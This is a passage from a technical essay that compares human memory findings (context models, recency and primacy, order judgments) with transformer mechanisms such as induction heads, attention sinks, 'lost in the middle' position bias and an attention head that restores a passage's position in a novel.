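Some of the difference may come from the tasks. A participant in free recall can choose any remaining word, so going backwards isn't a mistake. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and a text that repeats a word from a list is more likely to continue the list than to reverse it. A fairer test would be to ask a model to recall the words in any order, then calculate the lag-CRP from its answers.

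The difference in range is harder to attribute to the task. In the experiments with arithmetic between words, people still recalled neighbouring words one after another, even though the words had not been adjacent in time. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* uses such results to argue that the brain's record of time covers a very wide range but becomes coarser for older events. An induction head has no such record. If filler tokens separated the list words, it would attend to the first filler token after the repeated word and predict that token.

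### Strict forward order as a special case of CMR

A defender of the analogy can reply that CMR doesn't require a broad curve. With β = 1 and γ = 0, it recalls a list in strict forward order, so it predicts the spike at lag +1 seen in transformers. On this view, people and transformers use the same mechanism with different parameters.

Some human evidence supports treating strict order as one end of a range. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* simulates one participant's free recall, changing only γ. Lowering γ from the value fitted to that person's free recall to the value fitted to serial recall makes the curve lean further forward.

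*Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* notes that people who prefer short lags tend to recall more words. Mundorf and Healey limit this relationship to unrelated words that people are trying to learn. Zhang and colleagues worked out that the best policy in CMR is to start with the first word and go forwards, and they found that the best performers came closest to it. A transformer can access every token in its prompt, so it may be better able than any person to follow this policy.

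This is a reasonable explanation of why the curves differ, but it removes most of what made CMR useful as a hypothesis. At these settings, CMR predicts nothing that a plain induction head doesn't. It no longer predicts backward steps or support for words further along the list, and it keeps no trace of earlier words that could help tell one list from another. A spike at lag +1 is therefore equally good evidence for CMR and for an induction head, which is the simpler account and doesn't require a theory of human memory.

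The evidence about ideal recall is also less relevant than it seems. Zhang and colleagues' policy covers both where to start and which word to go to next, but in the experiments with bare lists, the experimenters choose the starting word. These experiments also measure only one step, so they can't show whether the model would go through the whole list efficiently.

To revive the hypothesis, an experiment would have to find behaviour that CMR can explain only with β below 1. It could put the same three filler tokens after every word on a list, then repeat one word with its fillers and record what the transformer predicts next. With β = 1, CMR's context would contain only the last filler, which comes before every list word except the first, so CMR couldn't identify which word followed the repeated one. A plain induction head would fail for the same reason. With a lower β, the context would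 keep a trace of the repeated word, which would favour the next word on the list.

Induction heads that match several preceding tokens might also succeed with three fillers. Lengthening the filler would help distinguish the two explanations, since CMR would be favoured if the correct word gradually lost its advantage, and these induction heads if it lost it abruptly.

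## Recency, primacy and the weak middle of long contexts

The serial position curve shows which parts of a list people remember best, which lag-CRPs do not. People recall the first items (primacy) and the last items (recency) better than those in the middle. Since 2023, researchers have reported a similar dip in performance when a language model has to find something in the middle of a long prompt. We can infer little about the mechanism from the serial position curve, as SAM's good fit to Murdock's lists showed. Psychologists learned more about the curve's causes by adding distracting tasks at different points in the experiment.

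### How distraction separates the causes of recency

Murdock's 1962 lists had 10 to 40 words. Recall was higher for the first three or four words and roughly the last eight than for the words in between. Recall was flat across that middle stretch, which was longer in longer lists.

In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed that different factors affect the two ends of the serial position curve. When they presented words more slowly, people recalled more of the early and middle words but no more of the last few. When people counted aloud for 30 seconds between a 15-word list and the recall test, the recency effect vanished and the rest of the curve hardly changed.

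These results fit a theory with two memory stores. The last few words are still in a small short-term store when the list ends, and counting pushes them out. People remember the first words well because they keep repeating them to themselves, which helps fix them in long-term memory. In 1971, Dewey Rundus asked people to rehearse aloud and found that they repeated the first words most often.

In 1974, Robert Bjork and William Whitten gave people a distracting task after every item on the list, including the last. The final distraction should have emptied the short-term store, as counting did in Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, but the recency effect still appeared. A store that holds the last few words can't explain this. The effect seems to depend on how recent the last items are compared with the spacing between items.

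### How a context model explains both results

In CMR, the context at the time of the test cues the first recall. Each new item, whether a word or a piece of arithmetic, multiplies the match between the current context and each stored context by ρ. If $k$ items have arrived since a word's context was stored, counting the word itself, the match with that context is $\rho^k$.

Suppose a person studies ten words with β = 0.5, which makes ρ about 0.866, and a distracting task counts as eight items. The table gives each word's chance of being recalled first under Howard and Kahana's softmax rule with τ = 0.2.

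| When the distraction occurs | Word 10 | Word 9 | Word 8 | Word 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 21% | 8% | 0.1% |
| After the list | 26% | 18% | 13% | 4% |
| After every word | 60% | 8% | 5% | 4% |

A delay after the list multiplies every match by 0.32. This narrows the gaps between matches, and the softmax depends on those gaps. With 20 distractors instead of eight, word 10 has a 12% chance of being chosen, close to the 10% it would have if the choice were random. Distraction after every word leaves word 10's match at 0.27 but cuts word 9's from 0.24 to 0.08, so word 10 is again clearly the best match.

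The explanation depends on the softmax. If the chance of recall were proportional to the match, a delay would not change it, because a delay shrinks every match by the same proportion. Some psychologists also assume a short-term store to explain part of the recency effect in immediate recall. CMR explains less about primacy, which it produces by giving early words extra strength.

### "Lost in the middle" from 2023 to 2026

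The best-known report of a weak middle in language models is *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which first appeared in 2023. Liu, Lin and colleagues asked models to answer questions from a set of documents and to look up values in a long list of key–value pairs, and varied the position of the relevant item. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 according to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), did best when the relevant item was at the very start or end of the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared this pattern to the one seen in human memory.

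Those models are long out of date, and later results show no single pattern. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no dip in the middle when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about single facts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested models that screen text for safety problems. On prompts, the average gap between the ends and the middle grew from 7 percentage points for the shortest inputs to 31 at 16,000 tokens, but two models showed no weakness in the middle. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which combines images and text, accuracy was 45% when the relevant passage came first, 32% in the middle and 29% at the end. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the opposite tendency for large models reading ordinary text, which usually do better with the end than the start.

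Some of this variation is probably noise. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) found that tests with few questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of position. Variation can also arise because the material differs between positions. In *StepBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was better at restoring a missing step in the middle of a procedure (82%) than at the start (77%) or the end (75%), but the procedures differed between positions.

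The content of the surrounding text may matter more than position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school-level maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other problems or unrelated prose. They used 50 problems per condition. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle. Each older model is followed by a newer one from the same company.

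| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −26 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |

The loss has nearly vanished on solved problems in three of the four newer models, but it remains large on unsolved problems in all four. Unrelated prose used as filler generally caused smaller losses, which suggests that the models don't simply read the middle badly. With prose filler, three of the four older models in the table stayed within 4 points at every length, while the fourth, the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B, lost about 30. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens.

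The errors also suggest confusion between problems. In the older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A model that solves the wrong problem may still have retrieved the right one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that their results with unsolved problems may reflect this kind of distraction. They did not test the start of the prompt, so they can't show whether any model has a U-shaped curve.

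A U-shape is therefore no longer a safe general description of language models, though some still have a weak middle on some tasks. A brief search found no comparable tests of the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Position bias from the architecture

A transformer can favour some positions before it has learned anything, because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose there are four tokens and the attention heads spread their attention evenly. After one layer, position 4 contains equal parts of all four tokens. In the second layer it again takes equal parts of positions 1 to 4, but position 2 is now half token 1 and position 3 is a third token 1. Token 1 therefore reaches position 4 by several routes, while token 4 reaches it only through position 4 itself.

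| Share of each token at position 4 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old content | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the first three rows. Under mild assumptions, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, even if attention is uneven. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this. If each step of distance lowers the attention score by $m$, then after $t$ layers the most influential token is about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With 24 layers and $m$ = 0.1, that is about 228 positions. Influence then falls off on both sides of this point, which is the reverse of a U-shape.

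The last row of the table adds the residual stream, which the attention-only theory leaves out. Token 4 now keeps much of its own content, token 1 still benefits from its many routes, and a U-shape appears. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimated from the models themselves how much of a token's own content each layer keeps. Using these estimates reduced the average mismatch between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 under the attention-only theory to 0.09, across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

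Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same shape in GPT-2 and Qwen2 models with random weights. Removing the rotary position encoding from Qwen2 made almost no difference. The ratio between the strongest and weakest positions was about 100 to 1 before training and 1,000 to 1 after. Training also spread the advantage at the end from the final token alone to the last 10–15% of the text.

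Chowdhury calls the weak middle a "structural inevitability" but measures how strongly each input position affects the output, not whether a model can retrieve what is there. An induction head that finds a match can give nearly all its attention to one token, wherever that token is in the context. The architecture may make it harder for a model to learn to use the middle, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's flat curve suggests that training can overcome this.

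Wu and colleagues also found that training data matter. They trained small attention-only networks to find the one labelled item, out of eight, that matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured the start, and networks with more layers favoured it more strongly, but there was no U-shape. The U-shape appeared when the match was always first or last and the network had a position encoding. With only the causal mask, the network learned to favour the first item but not the last.

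### Training models on two memory tasks

Human memory may also be adapted to the demands placed on it. Psychologists have found, in news articles, emails and social media posts, that recent information is more likely to be needed again, so it makes sense that people recall it more easily. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether such demands could produce the curve in language models. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights, each for 25 passes through 100,000 lists of 64 nouns.

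In the free recall task, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so every word was equally important. In the running span task, the model had to output only the last few words, and a cue at the end specified how many, from one to seven with equal probability. The last word was therefore always needed, the seventh from the end was needed one time in seven, and earlier words were never needed. In a combined task, the model had to output the last few words and then the whole list.

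| Training task | GPT-2 models | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Nearly perfect recall, starting from the first words | Same |
| Running span | Better recall towards the end | Same |
| Both together | U-shaped recall | Nearly perfect recall, starting from either end |

With free recall alone, the models recalled almost every word, so the primacy effect was in which word they recalled first. They also tended to go through the list in order. Training didn't require this, because the correct answers gave the words in random order, with ten different orders per list. If every remaining word is equally likely to come next and the model always outputs the most probable word, even a tiny preference for the first word could decide where recall starts. Starting with the first word therefore doesn't show that the models remembered it better.

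The recency effect in running span is also unsurprising, because that task rewarded the models only for recalling the end of the list. The combined task is more interesting, but its design allows another explanation. The models output the last few words just before recalling the whole list, so those words were in the context twice, which could have made them easier to recall. Asking for the whole list first would avoid this problem.

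Salvatore and colleagues also trained the models to fill gaps in a repeated part of a list of symbols, which is closer to ordinary language modelling. Training on both questions about the whole list and questions weighted towards the end again produced a U-shaped curve, though only a slight one in Llama. What a model is trained to do can therefore change its curve while its architecture stays the same, which the causal mask alone can't explain.

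Architecture still matters, because the same task demand can produce primacy in one model but not in another. Salvatore and colleagues gave the free recall task to a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, and to T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every word attend to every other. The recurrent network recalled the first words best and usually started with the first. T5 recalled words about equally well from every position and was about equally likely to start with any of them.

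Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy needs both a task that draws evenly on the whole list and left-to-right processing. But T5 and the recurrent network differ in many other ways, and T5 still writes its answers from left to right. A cleaner test would be to train the same transformer twice, with and without the causal mask on the study list. If the mask causes primacy, the model trained without it should be equally likely to start recall anywhere in the list.

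### Disrupting attention sinks

An attention sink is an early token, usually the first, that receives much attention from many heads although it carries little meaning. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and every later position can attend to the first token. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to their theorem, citing experiments in which limiting each position to a window of recent tokens left the sink on the first token of the whole text, as the theorem predicts. Replacing the softmax with a function that can assign zero attention weakened the sinks.

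Attention sinks might explain why recall favours the start of a list. To test this, Salvatore and colleagues looked for heads in which the first token received, on average, more than 80% of the attention from the positions that could attend to it. They then disrupted attention in the layers that contained such heads.

In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, and most at the first position. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape and recalled less across the entire list, while Llama got worse only near the start. Running span showed no significant loss, which makes general damage a less likely explanation, although running span is an easier task that requires seven words at most.

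In GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall across the whole list, whereas disrupting attention to any other position harmed recall only of that word and its neighbours. Attention sinks are therefore unlikely to work simply by giving early words an advantage. Heads with no match may normally attend to the sink, where their attention does no harm, and without it they may add information from irrelevant words to the residual stream. This interference would matter more when a model has to search the whole list than when it uses only the end.

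### Choosing between earlier occurrences of a word

In most tests of position, a model must find one item, but in Experiment 1 of *Beyond Semantics*, a single cue has several valid continuations. One token appears 3 to 40 times in the prompt, each time followed by ten random tokens, and then once more at the end. Given A K … A R … A T … A, where the dots stand for the other random tokens, the model could continue with K, R or T. As in the bare-list tests, the researchers averaged over 5,000 random prompts to cancel out associations between particular words.

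All seven models showed the familiar spike at lag +1 after the earlier occurrences, but they differed in which occurrence they favoured. Mistral favoured later ones, while Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many. The test also included state-space models, which have no attention heads and compress their input into a fixed-size state. One of these, Falcon-Mamba, favoured the start. RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrent layers with short-range attention, had a U-shaped curve.

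*Beyond Semantics* interprets these results as strong primacy and recency effects, similar to "lost in the middle". The individual profiles support a weaker conclusion, that position matters but its effect varies between models. The test also measures preference rather than ability. A model that gives T a higher probability than K might still retrieve K correctly if the prompt made clear which one to retrieve.

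Falcon-Mamba and the recurrent network both favour early items, so a model can show a primacy effect without attention sinks of the usual kind. Both read from left to right, but neither has the many attention routes that favour token 1 in the four-token example. Several mechanisms can therefore produce a primacy effect, and finding one in a transformer isn't enough to tell which mechanism is responsible.

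### Which parts of the human explanation carry over

The idea that memory adapts to demand has the best support. In training experiments, Salvatore and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both changed the demand and obtained a different curve. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) adds weaker evidence from a much larger model, Hunyuan-A13B, which initially had trouble retrieving text from 30% to 80% of the way through a long input. Further training on long texts greatly reduced the problem, but it may have improved retrieval in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of demand.

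Rehearsal has no obvious counterpart in transformers. A person can go back to the first word while the list continues, but a transformer processes each position of a prompt once per layer. The early tokens' many routes through the causal mask exist even in an untrained model, so they are not equivalent to rehearsal, though they may resemble it. The closest parallel would be a model that repeats parts of its prompt in its written reasoning before it answers, which none of the primacy experiments above allowed.

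A short-term store has no clear counterpart in transformers either. In ordinary attention, the keys and values of every earlier token remain available, so new tokens don't push old ones out. Some models have layers that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens and so lose access to older text. But the U-shapes in GPT-2 arose without any such limit.

Temporal context could cause recency in transformers, but the tendency of some models to favour the end of their context doesn't support it over simpler explanations, such as a position encoding that lowers attention scores with distance.

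### Delay and distractor tests for transformers

The human experiments offer a way to separate these explanations, but none of the studies above makes the full comparison. Ordinary long-context tests resemble a filled delay because moving a fact from the end of the context to the middle puts more text after it. But the move also leaves less text before it by the same amount, so these tests change two things at once.

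Experiment 1 of *Beyond Semantics* resembles Bjork and Whitten's design. Random tokens separate the possible answers from each other and the last answer from the final cue. Mistral's preference for later occurrences therefore persists despite distraction after every item. The paper also varies the spacing, but it doesn't lengthen the final gap on its own, whereas Glanzer and Cunitz did.

A complete test would give a model a list with no filler, with filler only after the list, and with filler after every item. It would then ask for the list words and compare how strongly the model favours the last ones. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

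| Source of recency | Filler only after the list | Filler after every item |
|---|---|---|
| A store or attention window that the filler exceeds | Recency disappears | Recency stays absent |
| Temporal context, as in CMR | Recency weakens | Recency returns |
| A fixed penalty on attention scores per step of distance | Preference among list words stays the same | Preference for the last word grows |
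| A learned habit of retrieving whatever comes just before the cue | The model retrieves filler | The model retrieves filler |

The third row follows from the softmax. If each token of distance lowers the score by $m$, the last word gets $e^m$ times as much attention as the word before it, provided both match the query equally well. Filler after the list moves both words back by the same amount, so the ratio doesn't change, although the filler may take attention from both. With eight filler tokens after every word, neighboring words are nine tokens apart and the ratio rises to $e^{9m}$.

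The delay condition is therefore the best test of CMR against a simple distance penalty. If recency weakened after a delay and returned when filler separated the words, that would be good evidence for something like temporal context. For models trained from scratch, as in Salvatore and colleagues' study, the training data would also need filler, at random points and in random amounts. Otherwise, models that had seen only 64-word lists might fail simply because the prompt was unfamiliar.

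## An attention head that recovers when a passage was read

If remembering an event brings back the temporal context stored with it, that context could also help people judge whether the event came early or late. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar process in language models that had a whole novel in their prompt. In each of two models, they found one attention head that recovers a passage's position in the book, and showed that the model uses this information to judge which of two passages came first.

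### Two theories of order judgments

Psychologists have two main explanations of how people judge the order of events. One is the time-signal theory, in which the brain stores each event with the current state of a signal that changes over time. Remembering an event restores the state stored with it, and people judge order by comparing the restored states. Temporal context is one candidate for the signal, and brain recordings give it some support. *Neural Temporal Context Reinstatement of Event Structure During Memory Recall* reports that scalp recordings from 170 people during free recall reflected the temporal context from the study phase.

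In the narrative theory, people work out the order of events from what happened. A detective can't question suspects about a murder before it happens, so a reader who remembers both events can put them in order without any record of time. *The causal structure and computational value of narratives* (Chen and Bornstein, 2024) describes the effect of causal structure on memory for events as powerful.

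Story knowledge can also mislead people. Frisoni, Di Ghionno and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a narrative template on memory*, showed 18 people the first 60 minutes of an 87-minute film. A day later, the participants marked on a timeline of those 60 minutes when short clips had occurred. They placed clips from the last 20 minutes too early, as if leaving room for the ending they had not seen. None reported being aware of this.

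People may use both a time signal and inference from the story to judge when they read a passage. If the text were in scrambled order, the time signal would still follow the order of reading, but inference from the story would give no answer or the wrong one.

### One novel, 97 readers and two models

Pink and colleagues tested people's memory of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They recruited members of the online reading community Goodreads who had finished the novel within the past 30 days. Each person saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages and judged which passage in each pair came first. The analysis includes 97 people who correctly answered at least three of four plot questions. They made 990 judgments about 296 pairs.

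Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025) report in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* that these judgments are a subset of a larger collection. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) collected the full set for *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, testing 155 readers an average of 7.5 days after they finished the book. The readers were right 64% of the time with 50-word passages and 56% with 20-word passages. They did reliably better than chance only when the passages were more than about 4,000 words apart. Their accuracy with the 50-word passages peaked at 76% for pairs more than 25,000 words apart.

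The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the whole novel, about 93,000 tokens, followed by two passages and the question of which came first. The researchers removed chapter numbers, dates and similar clues. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities of the answers, so that any preference for answering "A" or "B" would cancel out.

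Even if the models saw the novel during training, that probably doesn't explain their performance. In the 2024 study by Pink and colleagues, models without the book in their prompts stayed below 60%, and training two of them further on the text made no substantial difference.

### What the distance effect can show

People and models were close to chance when the passages were near each other and improved as the distance grew. Both models reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The 8B model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance, while the 70B model did better than people for passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

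This distance effect doesn't favour either theory, because any imprecise estimate of position would produce it, whether the imprecision comes from a faded time signal or a half-remembered plot. Suppose a reader's estimates of where passages occurred have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25,000 words. The reader will order 51% of pairs correctly when the passages are 1,000 words apart, 61% at 10,000 words and 76% at 25,000.

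The match between people and the 8B model is also less precise than it sounds. The 2025 analysis divided 296 pairs among eight distance ranges, or about 37 pairs per range, so the margin of error for the model's accuracy in one range is about 15 percentage points. There were also only about three human judgments per pair, too few to show clearly whether people and models find the same pairs difficult.

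Overall accuracy also depends on the length of the text. In the 2024 study, Mixtral-8x22B averaged 95% on excerpts of up to 2,500 words but 79% on excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words. A model that matches people on this novel might therefore outperform them on a short story. Pink and colleagues argued at the time that human episodic memory would not deteriorate with length in this way, and that a model's context is more like a very large working memory.

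### Shuffling the story

To test whether the models relied on the plot, Pink and colleagues divided the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks. They made four shuffled versions and tested the models on 600 new pairs from each. Both models still showed a strong distance effect, and their accuracy did not change significantly at any distance. The comparison could miss a modest drop, since the models were tested on only 296 pairs from the original novel. But if the models had relied mainly on the plot, they should have lost most of their ability to order the passages.

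Pink and colleagues considered it infeasible to ask people to read a shuffled novel, so we don't know how people would do on the same test. Experiments with shorter scrambled stories suggest that people do use the plot. Fisher (2025), in *Scrambled Narratives and Changes in Memory Composition Over Time*, gave 201 people a short story whose 26 events were in random order, then asked them to put descriptions of the events in the order they had read them. Some took the test immediately and others after delays of up to a week. With longer delays, people's answers became less like the order they had read and more like the story's original order, which they had never seen.

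Films produce a similar bias. In *Searching for Linearity*, Frisoni, Tosoni and Sestieri (2024) found that people who had watched a scrambled film misplaced clips toward their position in the story. In *Causal and Chronological Relationships Predict Memory Organization for Nonlinear Narratives*, which Fisher describes, Antony, Lozano and colleagues (2024) studied recall of *Memento*, a film that presents its scenes out of chronological order. People who were asked to recall the film exactly as they had seen it were still guided by the causal links between scenes.

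These human experiments kept scenes or events intact, which makes the original order easier to recover than from blocks of four sentences. Giving the models Fisher's scrambled story would make the comparison fairer. People's mistakes lean towards the original order, but the models' mistakes should not if they rely only on a time signal.

### Finding the time signal

The shuffling results suggest that the models store some record of position. Pink and colleagues looked for it in the value vectors, which hold the content an attention head can copy from each token. Because Llama 3.1 uses rotary position encoding, these vectors can contain positional information only if earlier layers added it to the residual stream.

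The search had four steps:

1. **Average each passage.** For each head, the researchers averaged the value vectors of a passage's tokens where the passage first appeared. They also averaged the head's outputs where the passage appeared again in the question.
2. **Find the main axis of variation.** They used a text of 60,000 random nouns, divided into 50-word passages, so there was no story to follow. For each head, they calculated the first principal component, which is the direction along which the averages differ most. The order of the passages played no part in this calculation except to decide which end of the axis counts as "late".
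3. **Test the axis on other texts.** They kept each axis fixed and used it to sort passages from a House of Commons transcript and the four shuffled novels. They compared the result with the true order by a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.
4. **Require the same axis at both stages.** A head scored highly only if the same axis put passages in order both when they first appeared and when they appeared again in the question.

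The last step excludes heads that only receive a time signal from elsewhere. Once one head has added the signal to the residual stream, many later heads may show it in their outputs without having retrieved it.

L8H11 (layer 8, head 11) scored far above the other heads in the 8B model, as did L14H21 in the 70B model. When a passage appeared in the question, L8H11 gave an average of 64% of its attention to the place where the passage first appeared, and L14H21 gave 39%. Each head thus finds the original passage and copies back a signal of its position. Replacing the main axis with one fitted directly to the passages' positions identified the same heads.

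### Removing and amplifying the signal

To test whether the models use the signal, Pink and colleagues changed the head's output along the time axis and left the rest of the output alone:

$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + (\alpha - 1)(\hat{w}\cdot o_t)\,\hat{w}.$$

Here $o_t$ is the head's output at token $t$, and $\hat{w}$ is the unit vector along the time axis. Setting α to 0 removes the signal, and values above 1 amplify it. For example, if two passages have coordinates of 2 and 5 on the axis, α = 0 moves both to 0, and α = 1.75 moves them to 3.5 and 8.75, widening the gap from 3 to 5.25. The researchers made this change only at the two passages in the question, so the model processed the novel itself normally.

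Removing the signal reduced accuracy by 10% to 15% in both models, to near chance. The drop looks small because the average includes many pairs of nearby passages that even the intact models could barely order. In the 8B model, the researchers repeated the test on every attention head, removing each head's own main axis. Only L8H11 was necessary for high accuracy. They tested 180 heads in the 70B model and again found that the head with the strongest time signal was the important one. Removing the main axis of some other heads improved the 70B model's accuracy, which they interpret as a sign that heads interfere with each other.

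Amplifying the signal in L8H11 by a factor of 1.75 raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%. This is good evidence for the time-signal account because damage to a model rarely makes it better at a task. The 9% figure may be an overestimate, since it is the best result from several values of α.

As a control, the researchers also scaled random directions in the head's output. This control is fairly weak because a random direction usually accounts for much less of the variation in the output than the main axis does. A stricter control would change the direction that accounts for the second-largest share of the variation. The tests on other heads partly address this weakness, since they also removed main axes.

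This experiment is less circular than the earlier ablations of induction heads. Pink and colleagues found their axis using random nouns and selected the head without using the models' order judgments, so the method did not guarantee that removing the axis would affect those judgments.

A stronger test would swap the two passages' signals, for example by changing coordinates of 2 and 5 to 5 and 2. If the model uses the axis to judge order, it should then reverse its answer, and its accuracy should fall below chance. If the axis only helps the model recognise the passages or do the task, accuracy should fall towards chance but not below it.

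### Where the signal comes from

The time signal doesn't seem to come from rotary position encoding. Pink and colleagues gave the 8B model ten sequences of 94,000 random tokens, with and without this encoding. L8H11's value vectors contained more information about position without it. In both cases, the main axis had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the one in the main experiments, while two random directions in a head's 128-dimensional output would usually have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. Since the similarity was the same with and without the encoding, the remaining difference probably comes from the change of text.

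A version of the model with random weights contained little information about position, which suggests that the model learns the signal during training. The signal survives without rotary encoding, but the researchers didn't test whether the model can still use it to judge order, because removing the encoding disrupts the model's outputs too much.

The signal could start with the causal mask. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see gives the first token 1% of its attention at position 100 and 0.01% at position 10,000. Later layers could use this shrinking share to estimate how far the text has progressed. Pink and colleagues don't establish how the signal arises or trace how later layers compare the two passages.

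EM-LLM, a modified version of the same 8B model, gives an indirect clue. It divides a text into episodes, and each layer attends to a short window of recent tokens and a few retrieved episodes. Pink, Saxena and Toneva found that it performed at chance on the whole novel, even when it retrieved the relevant episodes. They suggest that the retrieved episodes lack information about time. This would make sense if the signal can form only when the model attends to the full text, but the modification could also have disrupted the signal in some other way.

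### Other models and longer orderings

Pink and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B with texts of 8,000 tokens, and one head again stood out in each model. They also asked the 8B Llama model to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. In these tests they removed the head's whole contribution in the question instead of only its time axis. The Llama figures in the table are the paper's rank correlations converted into the share of pairs in the right order.

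| Model and task | Length of text | Intact | Head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, two passages | 8,000 tokens | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen, two passages | 8,000 tokens | 65% | 60% |
| Llama, four passages | 500 words | 82% | 77% |
| Llama, four passages | 25,000 words | 66% | 56% |

The results for Mistral and Qwen suggest that similar heads exist in other model families, but they don't show that the time axis is the part that matters. Pink and colleagues call all these results preliminary.

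The Llama results suggest that the head matters mainly in long texts. Removing it cut the model's advantage over chance by almost two-thirds in texts of 25,000 words, but by only about one-seventh in texts of 500 words. The model must have other ways to order passages in a short text.

Models may also use different heads when they can infer order from the wording. *Temporal Token Matters* (2026) studied questions about the order of events and found that the important heads attended to words about time or to markers of the text's structure. L8H11 is therefore unlikely to be a general mechanism for reasoning about time.

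### Position or temporal context

When a passage appears again, L8H11 finds its first occurrence and returns a signal stored there, much as recalling a word in CMR brings back the context in which the person studied it. A hypothesis from memory research led researchers to this head, and changing only the signal specified in the hypothesis altered the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. None of the experiments on CMR-like heads provides causal evidence this specific.

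But the signal behaves like a marker of position, not like the context that CMR describes. CMR's context is a blend of earlier words, so it would not change in the same direction in texts with different content. The axis in L8H11 came from random nouns, yet it also ordered passages from a parliamentary debate and a shuffled novel.

CMR's context also changes too quickly to cover a novel, at least with the settings that fit word lists and attention heads. CMR could judge the order of two passages by comparing their restored contexts with the current one, which should be more similar to the context of the more recent passage. But with β = 0.7, contexts 50 words apart overlap by less than one ten-millionth, if each word evokes an unrelated context. An overlap of 0.1 after 60,000 words would require a β of about 0.009. With so low a β, CMR would hardly distinguish neighbouring words, so it could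 not also produce the narrow lag curves of CMR-like heads.

The head may still carry information about earlier words in the other 127 dimensions of its output. The experiments show that any such information isn't enough for accurate order judgments, but a model might use it for other tasks. Pink and colleagues use "temporal context" broadly enough to include a position signal, and their results support the idea that the head restores a time signal in that broad sense. The results don't favour CMR over other theories that include such a signal.

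The finding is also relevant to how induction heads could work in models with rotary encoding. Q-composition with a position code requires position information in the residual stream, and L8H11's value vectors show that this information is available by layer 8. The tests used averages over 50-word passages rather than single tokens, so the information may be too coarse to locate the next word.

Indiana University's summary of its own group's research reports the opposite contrast, that people restore temporal context while language models often rely on a more local pattern. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can continue a list using only the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but to compare two distant passages it needs some information about where each one occurred.

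Most of the evidence comes from one task and two models released in 2024. Pink and colleagues didn't test hybrid models, which combine attention with other ways of storing a text. A brief search found no independent replication or published reply.

Two further experiments would show how close this mechanism is to CMR. The first would replace the 1,000 words before a passage with different text of the same length. A pure position signal should stay the same, whereas a context made of earlier words should change. The second would test whether the restored signal helps the model recall what came nearby, as temporal context does in CMR. After showing the model a passage from the novel, an experimenter could ask it for other events from the same part of the book, with and without the time axis in L8H11. Removing the axis should make the model less likely to choose events from nearby pages if the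 signal works like temporal context, but should not change its choices if the model uses the signal only to compare positions.

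## Interference and forgetting

People often fail to recall something because similar memories compete with it. A driver who uses the same car park every day may remember several spaces but not which one the car is in today. Psychologists call this interference. It is proactive when earlier learning makes later material harder to recall, and retroactive when later learning makes earlier material harder to recall. Several memory models explain interference by making retrieval depend on how well an item matches the cue relative to everything else in memory. The same rule describes attention in a transformer.

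### Competition in SAM and in attention

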